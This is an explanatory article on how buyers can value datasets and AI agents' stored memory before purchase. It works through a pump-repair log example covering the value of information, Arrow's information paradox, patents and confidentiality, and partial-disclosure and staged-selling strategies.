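# How buyers can judge data or an AI agent's memory before paying for it

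## What is sold when data or an agent's memory is sold

An information good is something whose value lies in its content and which its holder can copy at almost no cost. Examples include books, films, weather forecasts, customer databases and medical test results. Firms have long traded in them. In *Selling Supplemental Information*, Skënderaj (2025) names Acxiom, Experian and Nielsen among the data brokers that supply companies with information they could not gather themselves. Brokers also add missing details, such as age, household income or shopping habits, to the customer records a company already keeps. The memory of an AI agent is a newer candidate for sale. An agent here means a program, built on a language model, that uses tools to carry out a task step by step. Many agents store records of earlier tasks to do later ones better.

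Suppose an agent looks after the pumps in a group of factories. For each fault, it records the symptoms, the repair it ordered and whether the pump ran properly afterwards. After some years, its log holds 20,000 repairs. The agent has also summarized the log in one page of twelve rules, such as "if a pump vibrates only under load, check the coupling before the bearing". Another factory wants to buy the log, the page or both. Before it can decide what to pay, it has to know how useful each would be, which is harder to find out than how useful a pump would be.

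### An odd kind of good

Information usually costs a lot to make, but it only has to be made once. The 20,000 repairs took years of labour and many broken pumps, while copying the log takes seconds. Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) gives a kilogram of rice and an hour of an accountant's time as examples. Data is non-rival, so any number of firms can use the driving records of 10,000 cars at once without leaving less for the others.

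The factory group can sell its log to a hundred buyers and still have it, but it gives up exclusivity, which may matter a great deal if the buyers are competitors. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms may hoard data that would be useful to many others, because they fear a buyer will use it to replace them.

A buyer cannot return information the way they could return a pump, because they may keep a copy of a file and cannot unlearn a fact. This makes refunds risky for the seller, since a dishonest buyer can reclaim the money and keep the information. Letting buyers inspect information before they pay is risky too. Bergemann and Ottaviani (2021) explain in *Information Markets and Nonmarkets* that buyers may be sure of the value only once they have seen the information, and by then they may be able to use it without paying. Economists call such use expropriation, and it is central to Kenneth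 Arrow's 1962 argument that a buyer cannot value information without having it.

Bergemann and Ottaviani also describe a tension for society. Once the log exists, it is efficient to give it to everyone who could use it, since another copy costs nothing. But a firm that expects to give its log away has less reason to keep a careful one.

### What a piece of information is worth

Decision theory has an exact measure of what information is worth to a particular buyer: the best result the buyer can expect with it, minus the best result the buyer can expect without it. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) writes this as

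$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta) \mid s]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)]$$

Here $\theta$ is the fact the buyer does not know, $a$ is the buyer's action, $u$ is the payoff, and $s$ is the content of the information. In the first term, the buyer sees $s$ and then picks the best action, and the outer average is over all possible values of $s$. In the second term, the buyer picks one action without seeing $s$.

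Suppose a pump fault is equally likely to be type A or type B. The right repair saves 1,000 dollars and the wrong one saves nothing. A mechanic who guesses saves 500 dollars on average. A mechanic with a log that names the type correctly 80% of the time saves 800 on average, so the log is worth 300 dollars per fault. A log that was right 60% of the time would be worth 100, and one that was right half the time would be worth nothing. A factory with a hundred such faults a year should pay up to 30,000 dollars for a year's use of the better log, and a factory with two should pay up to 600.

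The log is worth 300 only when the two faults are equally likely. Suppose instead that nine faults in ten at the buyer's factory are of type A. Repairing for A every time then earns 900. When the log points to B, it is still more likely that the fault is A and the log is wrong (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18) than that the fault is B and the log is right (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). The mechanic therefore repairs for A whatever the log indicates, and the log is worth nothing. It is as accurate as before and still shifts the mechanic's beliefs, but never far enough to change a repair. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) shows more generally that the value of information depends on the information itself, what the buyer believed beforehand and the decision at hand, and that it is highest where the information breaks a tie between actions, as it does at even odds.

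The log's value also depends on the buyer's other sources. A factory whose own mechanics already identify the type 80% of the time earns 800 without the log, and adding the log, an independent source of the same accuracy, does not raise this. The two sources agree 68% of the time, and then the mechanics do what they would have done anyway. In the other 32% of cases the evidence cancels out, and either answer is equally likely to be right. The total is 64% plus half of 32%, which is 80% again. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* sets this result as an exercise. A third such source can settle the disagreements, because a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. The same log is worth 300 per fault to a buyer with no other source, nothing to a buyer with one, and 96 to a buyer with two.

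### What the buyer has to find out

This arithmetic assumes that the buyer knows the 80% figure. A factory that has been offered a log it has never opened doesn't know that figure, and it has four separate things to learn.

A file is authentic if it is what the seller claims. The log should record actual repairs to real pumps over the stated years. A language model could write 20,000 plausible entries at little cost, and if the causes in them are invented, using them to identify the fault type will work no better than tossing a coin. A buyer who paid 300 per fault for such a log would lose the whole payment.

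Quality is how accurate and informative the genuine content is. Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026), in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, study a buyer who wants to estimate some quantity from samples that a provider sells. In their basic case, the error of the estimate is proportional to $V/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $V$ is larger when each sample is less informative. This $V$ is not the value of information above. Data with four times the $V$ needs four times as many samples to reach the same error. The buyer therefore cannot judge data by the number of records alone, since 20,000 careless records may give no better an estimate than 5,000 careful ones. Hu and colleagues observe that the buyer usually cannot see $V$ before the purchase.

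Fit is how well the content suits this buyer. It depends on the buyer's tasks, the model its agent runs on, and the background knowledge needed to use the content. An excellent log of centrifugal pumps is of little use to a factory full of piston pumps, and a rule that calls for an alignment test is no use to an agent that cannot run one. Hu and colleagues define their $V$ relative to the quantity the buyer wants to estimate, which combines quality and fit in one number. This is convenient in a mathematical model, but in a market it helps to keep the two separate, because a seller can know the quality of a log without knowing what pumps the buyer owns.

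Novelty is how much the content adds to what the buyer already has. Existing knowledge can make a file worthless, as it did for the factory whose mechanics were already as accurate as the log, but it can also make a file valuable. In an example of Skënderaj's, a concert promoter sells to students, who would pay 50 dollars, and professionals, who would pay 100. Professionals make up 70% of the market. With no data, the promoter does best by charging everyone 100 dollars, which earns an average of 70 per potential customer. Knowing exactly who is a student and who is a professional would raise that to 85. A file on marital status is worthless on its own, because professionals are common enough among both married and unmarried people that 100 dollars remains the best price for each group. The file becomes valuable if the promoter already knows who lives in a house and who in an apartment, which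 by itself earns 73.40. Only students in houses and professionals in apartments are married, so the two files together identify every customer and earn 85, which makes the marital status file worth 11.60 per potential customer.

The seller knows most about authenticity and quality, and the buyer knows most about fit and novelty. In *The Design and Price of Information*, Bergemann, Smolin and Bonatti base their theory of data pricing on what the buyer knows. How much a buyer will pay depends on how good its existing information is, which the seller cannot observe. The buyer has little reason to reveal this, since a promoter who admits to having no data gives the broker reason to charge 15 for the complete file.

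A market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains this with used cars, the bad ones being "lemons" in American slang. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. Every car ought to be sold, since buyers value each one more than its owner does. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so a single price p covers them all, and only owners whose cars are worth less than p will sell. The average car on offer then has quality p/2, which is worth only three quarters of p to a buyer, so no car sells at any price. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to information. Careless or invented repair logs cost less to produce than honest ones and look much the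 same from outside, so a wary buyer offers the price of an average log and the owner of a good one keeps it.

### Logs, rules and preferences

An agent's memory comes in several forms, which behave differently on a market. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) places the raw log at the lowest level. It keeps the agent's step-by-step records almost unchanged, with one entry for each run. The highest level consists of rules that the agent, or another model, has drawn from many runs at once. Another survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), gives an example of how raw records become a rule. A user corrects the date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1, and the agent reduces the three events to one line saying that the user prefers DD/MM/YYYY.

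That line is also a stored preference. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a system that extracts such preferences from the log of a user's past requests. For errands like shopping, it keeps the user's explicit choices, including variants, quantities, addresses and times. A preference file is worth a good deal to an agent that serves the same person but almost nothing to one that serves someone else.

Distilled rules are easier to reuse on other tasks because they are written for that purpose. *Memory as Belief* (2026) includes its instructions for the model that writes the rules. The model receives several attempts at one task, each labelled a success or a failure, and must write advice that would help with similar but different problems. It must leave out names and figures specific to that case, and if every attempt failed, it may write only a warning or a check. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation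 for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) similarly turns records into short tips. This makes the rules more useful to the buyer's agent but harder for the buyer to judge, because the details removed are the evidence. "Check the coupling before the bearing" may be based on four hundred repairs or on two, and the page of rules would look the same. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* calls this step from events to general knowledge fragile and hard to validate.

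In principle the log is the better purchase. If the writer of the twelve rules used only the log, the rules are what statisticians call a garbling of it, a version that can be made from the log without any further information about the world. A theorem by David Blackwell, proved in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, implies that the log is then worth at least as much as the rules in every decision, to a buyer who can make full use of both. Real agents cannot, because a language model can take in only so much text at a time. *HabitusMem*, for example, has to cut a user's history down to a portion that fits before its model reads any of it. The single page of rules may be worth more to an agent that will never get through the log's 20,000 entries.

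The log and the twelve rules also differ in how much a buyer gets by inspecting them. A buyer who reads ten of the log's 20,000 records learns the layout and the outcome of ten repairs, and the seller still has 19,990 to sell. Jones and Tonetti define an idea as a set of instructions, and data as the raw material from which people make ideas. They point out that a firm can encrypt a large body of data and monitor who uses it, whereas engineers change jobs and take ideas with them. By these definitions, the log is data and the rules are an idea. A buyer who reads all twelve rules to judge them already has everything the seller is offering, and cannot give it back by deleting a file. A single rule is a twelfth of what the seller has, or more if it is the best one, and it tells the buyer little about the other eleven.

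## Arrow's argument that information cannot be shown and then sold

A buyer who reads all twelve rules and then declines to pay is exploiting a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow wrote of information that "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and that by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost". He made the point in one sentence of a chapter about whether a competitive economy spends enough on invention.

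Arrow treated invention as a way of producing information and gave several reasons why markets would produce too little of it. Research is risky, and insuring inventors against failure weakens their incentive to succeed. The results cost a lot to produce and almost nothing to share, so any price keeps out some people who could have used them. Other people can also use the results without paying. Legal rights only partly prevent this, because using information tends to reveal it and employees who know it change jobs.

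The paradox also weakens demand. Arrow suggested that buyers who cannot judge a piece of information may rely on what similar information has been worth in the past. Suppose repair logs have saved earlier buyers an average of 150 dollars per fault. At a price of 120 dollars, every factory that relies on the average will buy, including one whose mechanics are already as accurate as the log and will gain nothing. At 200 dollars, none of them will buy, including a factory for which the log is worth 300 dollars.

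Arrow concluded that private firms would invest too little in research, especially basic research, and that governments or other nonprofit bodies would have to make up the difference. Richard Nelson had reached a similar view in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), arguing that a firm cannot capture most of the gains from basic research. Nelson belonged to a group that studied research and development at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute where Arrow also worked on the question. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson called his 1959 paper and Arrow's "period pieces" and objected to explaining universities and public laboratories merely as responses to market failure.

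That criticism applies more to Arrow's policy conclusion than to the paradox, which is narrower than people sometimes think. Arrow accepted that information is sometimes sold, and gave newspapers as an example. Arrow also wrote that the paradox would be "no problem" for a seller who kept property rights in the use of the information.

### Three premises and a conclusion

Arrow's sentence, together with the condition about property rights, contains an argument with three premises:

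1. *Valuation.* The buyer cannot value the information without having it.
2. *Possession.* Once the buyer has seen the information, the buyer has it.
3. *Payment.* Once the buyer has the information, nothing compels payment.

A seller who shows the information therefore gives it away, but a buyer who has not seen it does not know how much to offer. This conclusion depends on all three premises. If a factory could value the log without seeing it, the owner would never have to show it. If a factory could read the log without retaining its contents, the owner could let anyone read it. If a court could make every user pay, the owner could publish the log and collect the money afterwards.

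The premises hold more strongly for some information than for other information. Suppose a treasure map leads to a chest holding 10,000 dollars, and digging costs 500. If the map has a one in five chance of being true, it is worth 1,500 dollars (0.2 × 10,000 − 500), and the buyer can work this out without seeing it. But the buyer needs a reason to think the chance is one in five and not one in a hundred. The seller has to worry that a buyer who sees the map will copy it, since one photograph captures all of it. Getting paid is less of a worry, because the seller can be present at the dig and claim a share of the chest.

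Whether showing a buyer a million-row database gives it away depends on how the seller shows it. A person who reads one row a second for eight hours will get through 28,800 rows, less than 3% of the total, and remember very few of them, while a program that opens the file can copy all of it in moments. Similarly, a mechanic would need more than forty working days to read the 20,000 repairs in the repair log at one minute each, but another factory's agent would need only a copy of the file.

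A recipe is the opposite case. The valuation premise fails because a restaurant owner can taste the dish and decide what the recipe is worth without reading it. But an experienced cook who reads the recipe once may remember it for good, so handing back the card would not undo the disclosure. The twelve rules are similar, and a buyer might judge them by how well the pumps run at a factory that follows them.

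All three premises hold for the news that a problem can be solved. Suppose everyone believes that a certain kind of bearing failure is unavoidable, and an engineer offers to sell the discovery that it can be prevented. The offer reveals the discovery, so other engineers learn that a solution is worth looking for and owe nothing for that knowledge. In a related example from Arrow, tests reveal that some metal resists high heat. An inventor who then examines chemically similar metals is using that discovery and ought in principle to pay something for it. Arrow thought patent laws would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle" to allow such payments on a large scale.

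### Can a buyer value information without seeing it?

Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's paradox and markets for nonproprietary information*, argues that most information is like the treasure map in that a buyer can know beforehand what it would be worth if it were true. A seller can usually say what the information is about without giving it away. Leppälä points out that if buyers could never value information before having it, nobody could ask a question without already knowing the answer.

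On this view, the buyer's uncertainty is about the seller. Leppälä calls the value of the correct information to the buyer its relevance, $R$. The seller's capability, $\kappa$, is the probability that the seller really knows what they claim to know. Reliability, $\rho$, is the probability that the seller will hand over what they know after taking the money. The most the buyer should pay is

$$p = \rho \kappa R$$

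A log that identifies faults 80% of the time was worth up to 30,000 dollars a year to a factory with a hundred faults. If the factory thinks there is an 80% chance that the seller has such a log, and a 90% chance that an owner of the log would deliver it, its chance of getting the log is 72% and it should pay at most 21,600 dollars. Leppälä adds that the buyer must also count the harm false information can do. If acting on a false log would cost the factory 20,000 dollars in wrong repairs, it should pay at most 16,000 dollars (0.72 × 30,000 − 0.28 × 20,000).

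A buyer can form a view of a seller's capability and reliability without seeing the information. Leppälä mentions signs such as professional credentials, reputation and money visibly spent on research. A company that has maintained pumps in fifty factories for ten years probably has a repair log. Leppälä accepts that buyers can't judge some information this way, but considers these special cases. Business ideas and screenplays may be impossible to describe without giving away the central idea, and in the purest case, a string of binary digits, the only description is the string itself.

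The objection largely holds for the log, whose owner can disclose the kinds of pump it covers, the years and the number of repairs while giving away almost nothing of value. But Leppälä's model treats information as a fact that the seller either knows or doesn't, while the quality of a log is a matter of degree. A log that is right 80% of the time is worth 300 dollars per fault and one that is right 60% of the time is worth 100, and an honest seller may not know which they have. Relevance is also harder to judge than the model assumes, because it depends on how much of the log the buyer's own mechanics already know, which a description may not reveal.

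The objection is weaker for the rules. One of them could fairly be described as "a rule about which part to check first when a pump vibrates only under load", and a good engineer might work out the rule from that description. The objection fails completely for the news that a problem is solvable.

The valuation premise therefore holds only in a narrower form. A buyer can often value information as the seller describes it, but cannot confirm from the description that the information is as good as described. The seller still has more options than Arrow's sentence suggests, because evidence of quality may come from sources other than the full content.

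Leppälä also uses the buyer's uncertainty to answer another of Arrow's worries. Arrow noted that any one purchaser can destroy the seller's monopoly by reproducing the information at little or no cost. But a reseller has to convince buyers too. Suppose a research firm sells information to several competing manufacturers. A manufacturer that offers to resell it has a reason to sell false information instead, because the truth would help a rival. The other manufacturers foresee this and buy from the research firm, which keeps its market without any legal right to it.

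In a large market of anonymous consumers, who are not rivals, the original seller's advantage is that buyers saw it pay to find the information, whereas anyone can claim to have bought a copy. Prices still fall over time as more people own copies, but in Leppälä's model the original seller earns about 37% of what the information is worth to everyone, however patient buyers are. The model assumes that a seller with nothing to gain by lying will tell the truth. Leppälä concedes that without this assumption trade would disappear.

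Leppälä observes that if buyers had no trouble valuing information, the original seller would have no market power. A seller who makes the log easy for buyers to check may therefore also make it easier for them to resell copies.

### Can the law make the buyer pay?

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited time, so the inventor can explain it to a buyer and still have something to sell. This addresses Arrow's premise that a buyer who has seen the information has no reason to pay for it. The patent does not itself help the buyer value the invention.

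Gans, Hsu and Stern (2007), in *The Impact of Uncertain Intellectual Property Rights on the Market For Ideas*, tested whether Arrow's paradox matters in practice. For inventions that start-ups eventually licensed to other firms, they compared the date of each licence with the date the US patent office told the start-up which claims it would allow. Start-ups signed licences at a rate 70 to 80% higher after this notice. In a market without friction, the notice should not affect the timing, because the two sides could sign early at a price that reflected the odds of getting a good patent. The increase was smaller where start-ups could rely on copyright, or were in places such as Silicon Valley, where reputation and brokers may partly substitute for patent protection. The sample was modest, and it left out inventions that were never licensed, so it cannot show how many sales the paradox prevented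 altogether.

The American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999 provides a second test. It required patent applications to be published 18 months after filing. Previously, they had stayed secret until the patent was granted. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* reports that licensing delays in the biomedical industry shortened by about ten months on average after the change. If inventors had no protection, publication should have left buyers with no reason to pay. Licensing instead happened sooner, as one would expect if applicants had already secured a claim and buyers lacked information.

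The fear of copying also appears to affect which firms deal with each other. Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), in *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, examined which of 1,646 start-ups funded in the 1990s took investment from established corporations. Where legal protection was weak, a corporation was less likely to invest in a start-up whose invention was aimed at the corporation's own industry. Where protection was strong, it was more likely to do so. Their explanation is that corporations will not invest until they have seen the invention, and entrepreneurs are reluctant to show it to a company that could imitate it. The study infers this reluctance from the pattern of deals, and it provides little evidence about start-ups that found no funding, since every one in the sample did. Still, the reversal would be hard to explain if disclosure were harmless. It suggests that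 the paradox is most severe between firms in the same business, which often have the most use for the information. For the pump log, those are other companies that maintain pumps.

Such evidence comes from inventions, and most information, such as a record of what went wrong with some pumps, cannot be patented. Even for inventions, patents are uncertain rights. Gans and colleagues cite estimates that a US patent took 28 months on average to be granted, and they note that few patents ever reach a final court judgment on their validity. Fifty years after the original chapter, Arrow (2012), in *The Economics of Inventive Activity over Fifty Years*, reported an impression from talking to lawyers and businessmen that patents matter only for a limited range of products, such as pharmaceuticals. Arrow also wondered why inventors seemed to earn so little from licences, when in theory they should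 often earn more by licensing a more efficient producer. The paradox is one possible explanation, though Arrow did not give it there.

Survey data fits that impression. *Innovation and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) used American firms' answers to Census Bureau surveys from 2008 to 2015. Patenting was relatively uncommon, though the firms that patented accounted for most research and development. Larger firms used legal protection much more than smaller ones, and differences in the kind of research they did could not easily explain this. A small firm with a good log is therefore less likely than a large one to have such protection.

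Copyright applies to more material than patents do but gives less protection, because it covers the way an author expresses something and leaves the facts and methods free to use. A factory that copies the seller's file may infringe copyright, but it does not infringe if its agent reads "check the coupling before the bearing" and starts checking couplings first.

Trade secret law fits the log and the rules better. It can cover any information that is useful in a business because competitors don't know it, including customer lists and knowledge of what does not work. The US Supreme Court reasoned in *Kewanee v. Bicron* (1974), as quoted by the law professor Hrdy, that without such protection the holders of secrets would "hoard rather than disseminate knowledge". But trade secret law has its own paradox, because it is hard to know whether a secret deserves protection without first revealing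 it (Buccafusco et al., 2025).

Most sellers who want this protection ask the buyer to sign a confidentiality agreement before they disclose anything. In *Attracting Skeptical Buyers*, Anton and Yao (2008) explain that these agreements often fail because a court has to establish who knew what and when, and whether the buyer used what the seller disclosed. This is especially difficult when the buyer was already working on similar ideas. Courts are also unwilling to enforce penalties large enough to deter every buyer. Anton and Yao list disputes over game ideas, a method for making petroleum storage tanks, and an advertising campaign with a chihuahua.

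Suppose a factory reads the twelve rules under such an agreement and declines to buy, and six months later its mechanics are checking couplings before bearings. The seller would have to prove that the mechanics learned this from the rules and not from their own repairs. Buyers, in turn, worry that a court will hold them liable for an idea they already had. Anton and Yao cite a survey in which nearly half of 243 corporations refused to examine an unsolicited idea until the inventor had waived any claim to confidentiality. Many inventors agree because they may otherwise find no buyer willing to listen.

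Michael Burstein, a legal scholar, goes further and doubts that a healthy trade in information needs intellectual property rights. Written Description's *Are intellectual property rights necessary for robust innovation?* (2012) summarizes his article, which uses examples from software and biotechnology to describe how parties exchange information without these rights. Holders can divide information into parts, rely on contracts or industry customs, and combine these methods. Gans and colleagues similarly found that patents mattered less where reputation and brokers were available. Patents do seem to make some sales happen sooner, but the effect depends on what else the seller can use, and the seller of a repair log will mostly have to rely on methods other than patents.

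### Neighbouring problems

Arrow's paradox is easy to confuse with the lemons problem, another reason sales fail when buyers cannot judge quality. A buyer can solve the lemons problem for a used car by taking it to a mechanic, and if the buyer then walks away, the seller still has the car. Inspecting a repair log may leave the mechanic with a copy, which is how inspection causes Arrow's paradox. The two problems can also occur together, since a log that nobody may inspect is easy to fake.

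Hold-up arises when one side has spent money that pays off only with a particular partner. If the log's owner spends 5,000 dollars converting it to a format that only one factory uses, that factory can then lower its offer. The owner may lose the 5,000 dollars but can still sell the log elsewhere. A contract signed before the conversion would prevent this, because both sides know what they are agreeing to, but one signed before disclosure commits the buyer to pay for something it cannot yet judge.

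Experience goods are goods whose quality buyers discover by using them, such as a meal or a new brand of coffee. A café has a reason to serve good coffee because satisfied customers come back, but a factory that has learned the twelve rules never needs to buy them again, however good they were. Leppälä makes the general point that a buyer gains the value of a piece of knowledge only once. A seller who adds new repairs to the log every month is closer to the café's position, because buyers may return for the new entries.

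None of the remedies for these other problems removes the paradox by itself. That takes a device that makes at least one of the three premises false:

| Device | Premise it denies | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, copyright, trade secrets, confidentiality agreements | Payment | A court can make an unauthorized user pay |
| Partial disclosure | Valuation | Part of the content shows what the rest is worth |
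| Free samples | Valuation | A few records show the quality of the dataset |
| Certificates and reputation | Valuation | The buyer relies on an outside check or on the seller's past dealings |
| Payment after the result | Payment | The buyer agrees in advance to pay according to how well the information works |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Valuation | The seller proves a statement about hidden data and reveals nothing else about it |
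| Buyers' agents that forget | Possession | A program reads the content for the buyer and keeps none of it if there is no sale |
| Protected hardware | Possession | Programs examine the content inside a machine that even its owner should not be able to look into |

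## Revealing part of the content to sell the rest

Suppose the owner of the repair log shows a factory 2,000 of its 20,000 repairs, free and with no agreement. The owner can no longer sell those records to that factory, but giving them away still makes sense if they convince the factory that the other 18,000 are worth buying. Economists call this a signal. It is informative because a seller with less to offer could not afford to do the same, or could not do it at all.

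Two inventors approach the same manufacturer, one with know-how worth 100 and the other with know-how worth 40, and the manufacturer cannot tell them apart. The stronger inventor knows everything the weaker one knows and can reveal any part of their own know-how. If the stronger inventor reveals know-how worth slightly more than 40, the manufacturer can rule out the weaker one and will pay up to almost 60 for the rest. The weaker inventor reveals nothing and sells for 40.

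This strategy depends on those numbers. If the weaker inventor had 60, the stronger one would have to give away 60 to sell 40, and would do better to stay silent and get 60. The strategy also depends on the gap between the two inventors. Most manufacturers hear from many inventors, including some with nothing to sell, so an inventor who stays silent earns nothing. If there are inventors at every level, one with 99 can reveal anything up to 99, so the inventor with 100 has to reveal nearly everything to prove they have more.

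### Why the seller's wealth matters

*The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002) found that a seller can escape this trap by putting money at risk. In its model, two manufacturers are trying to develop the same product. Each succeeds with probability α without the seller's know-how, and with a higher probability θ if it has all of it. If only one succeeds, it earns Π, but if both do, competition eliminates the profit.

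The seller first reveals some know-how to both manufacturers, who may use it freely. Each then offers a contract that depends on the outcome, because a court can see whether the product succeeded but not who learned what from whom. The contract may require the seller to pay the manufacturer if that manufacturer is not the only one to succeed. The seller can pay at most its wealth, L, which serves as a bond. The seller accepts one offer and reveals the rest of the know-how only to that manufacturer.

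When L is less than αΠ, the seller reveals know-how that by itself would give a success probability of

$$r = \frac{L}{\Pi} + \left(1 - \frac{L}{\alpha\Pi}\right)\theta$$

and expects to earn

$$\frac{\theta-\alpha}{\alpha}\,L$$

Since r rises with θ, the manufacturers can work out from what the seller reveals how much it has in total. Suppose the product is worth 1,000,000 dollars, each manufacturer has a 20% chance on its own, and the seller's know-how would raise this to 60%:

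| Seller's bond (dollars) | Success probability from the part given away | Seller's expected earnings (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 58% | 20,000 |
| 50,000 | 50% | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 40% | 200,000 |
| 200,000 | 20% | 400,000 |

A seller with no money reveals all of the know-how and earns nothing, while a seller with 200,000 dollars reveals nothing new to the manufacturers and collects its full value.

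The contract in the 50,000 row shows why the bond works. If only the manufacturer succeeds, it pays the seller 450,000 dollars. Otherwise, the seller pays the manufacturer 50,000. The manufacturer has a 60% chance of success and its rival, using the free part, has a 50% chance, so the manufacturer succeeds alone 30% of the time. The seller's expected gain is therefore 100,000 dollars (0.3 × 450,000 − 0.7 × 50,000).

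A weaker seller with know-how of 50% could imitate the stronger seller by revealing everything it has. It would then have nothing left to add, and the manufacturer, working alone, would succeed only 25% of the time. The imitator would expect 75,000, the same as it would earn by being honest. Without the bond, a contract worth the same 100,000 to the stronger seller would pay 333,333 on success and nothing otherwise. The weaker seller would then expect 83,333 from imitating, so it would do so.

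A more valuable product does not raise the seller's expected earnings. If the prize doubles to 2,000,000 dollars and the bond stays at 50,000, the manufacturers bid more for any know-how the seller withholds, which makes imitation more tempting. The seller then has to reveal 55% instead of 50%, and still expects to earn 100,000.

Anton and Yao conclude that an inventor who spends everything on improving an idea may be unable to profit from it, and may do better to sell earlier or find a backer first. The bond could be cash, a low salary combined with stock options, or a small company that the seller hands over as part of the deal. In *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (Anton and Yao, 2005), a seller who can legally protect part of the know-how does better by selling that part first and using the proceeds as a bond for the rest. The log's owner might sell a licence for its monitoring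 software before offering the repairs. All these results assume that bidders know the odds and the seller's wealth exactly, which a factory buying a log would not.

### Giving up the right to sue

Buyers often insist that a seller waive confidentiality. Anton and Yao (2008) model why a seller with good know-how might choose to do so, giving up the right to sue.

Two manufacturers decide whether to talk to a seller who may be strong or weak. If the seller keeps the right to sue, a manufacturer that takes part, loses the bidding and later succeeds on its own has to pay damages, even if it used only its own ideas. If both take part, their competing bids also give the seller most of the gain, so each may prefer to stay away. If only one takes part, it pays the seller just enough to settle the threat of a lawsuit, and if neither does, the seller gets nothing. If the seller waives the right to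 sue, both manufacturers take part.

A strong seller might keep the right if manufacturers knew it was strong. But they don't know, and they are less willing to take part the more weak sellers there are. To attract them, the strong seller waives the right. The weak seller waives it too, because insisting on it would make the seller look weak. When weak sellers are common enough, manufacturers can eventually tell the two apart only if both waive the right.

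Waiving the right to sue forces the strong seller to reveal more. Suppose the manufacturers have a 20% chance of success on their own, which the weak seller's know-how raises to 50% and the strong seller's to 80%. With a waiver, the strong seller has to reveal 32%. If the seller keeps the right to sue, and damages equal a fifth of the prize, 28% is enough. The right is worth more to a weak seller, because a manufacturer that loses the bidding is more likely to succeed alone, and so owe damages, when the winner's know-how is weaker. This makes imitating a strong seller less attractive. The strong seller needs no bond here, and doesn't have to reveal as much as the weak seller has, because there are only two kinds of seller. A footnote in the paper calls the case where the strong seller reveals everything the weak one has "somewhat artificial" for the same reason.

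Partial legal protection can therefore have a drawback. *Contracting and the Disclosure of Ideas in the Innovation Process* (Martimort, Poudou and Sand-Zantman, 2011) studies an innovator who needs a developer to put in effort that nobody else can verify. When property rights are of middling strength, innovators with good ideas and those with bad ideas end up with the same contract, so the contract reveals little about the idea.

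### Charging for silence

Some know-how cannot be shown in part. Anton and Yao (1994) found in *Expropriation and Inventions* that even a seller with no money can earn a sizable share of the value of such know-how by revealing all of it to one firm and then negotiating.

Suppose the idea earns 100 for a firm that is the only one to use it, and 30 each if two firms use it. Once the first firm has the idea, it would lose 70 if its rival learned it too, so it would pay up to 70 to keep the seller quiet. It can usually pay less, because the rival would gain only 30 from the idea. The seller has a reason to go to the rival if the first firm offers much less than 30, but an offer of about 30 is enough to prevent that and leaves the first firm with about 70.

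The threat works because the seller would profit from carrying it out. Anton and Yao note that a cheated seller might tell the rival out of spite, but that spite cannot explain what happens when the first firm offers a small payment instead of nothing. The threat fails if competition between two firms using the idea would eliminate their profits, since the rival would then pay nothing for it. The rival also has to believe that the idea is good. In the model, the rival can make payment depend on profits, with terms that a seller of a worthless idea would not accept.

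Wealth has the opposite effect here. A seller with money can agree to pay a penalty, so the first firm can more easily write a contract that removes the seller's incentive to tell the rival. Anton and Yao therefore suggest that revealing everything may suit poor sellers better than revealing part.

### Selling in steps

A seller can also release information gradually and collect payment along the way. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Selling Information*, study someone who may be competent for a firm's project and can prove it, but risks not being paid once the firm has seen the proof. They show when it is best to give away some of the evidence and sell the rest "in dribs and drabs".

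Suppose the pump log's records show whether a new type of bearing suits another factory's pumps. Switching to the bearing would save the factory 30,000 dollars if it does and cost 20,000 if it doesn't, so the factory will switch only if it thinks the chance is above 40%. It thinks the chance is 20%, so learning the answer for certain would be worth 6,000 dollars to it (0.2 × 30,000), and that is the most it would pay for all the relevant records together. An owner who knows that the bearing works can't get more without showing the factory the records that prove it.

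Now suppose the owner releases the records in batches and the factory pays for each one before seeing it. If the bearing suits the pumps, every batch looks good. If it doesn't, each batch still has an even chance of looking good. As long as the batches look good, the factory's confidence grows:

| Batch | Factory's confidence beforehand | Most the factory would pay (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 |
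| 2 | 33% | 3,333 |
| 3 | 50% | 5,000 |
| 4 | 67% | 3,333 |
| 5 | 80% | 2,000 |

The first batch is worth nothing by itself, because even a good result leaves the factory below 40% and it would not switch, so the owner has to give that batch away. The next four bring in up to $13,667, and further batches would bring the total close to $16,000. That total is much more than $6,000 but only about half of what the factory saves. Hörner and Skrzypacz likewise find that the seller can collect only part of the value unless a third party is involved.

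Selling in steps mostly moves money from bad sellers to good ones. If the bearing doesn't suit the pumps, a batch soon looks bad and the payments stop. Averaged over both kinds of seller, the total payment is still 6,000 dollars. In *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement*, Rivera Mora and Rodriguez (2025) point out the same feature in Hörner and Skrzypacz's model, where a seller who doesn't yet know whether it is good or bad would be indifferent between selling in steps and selling everything at once.

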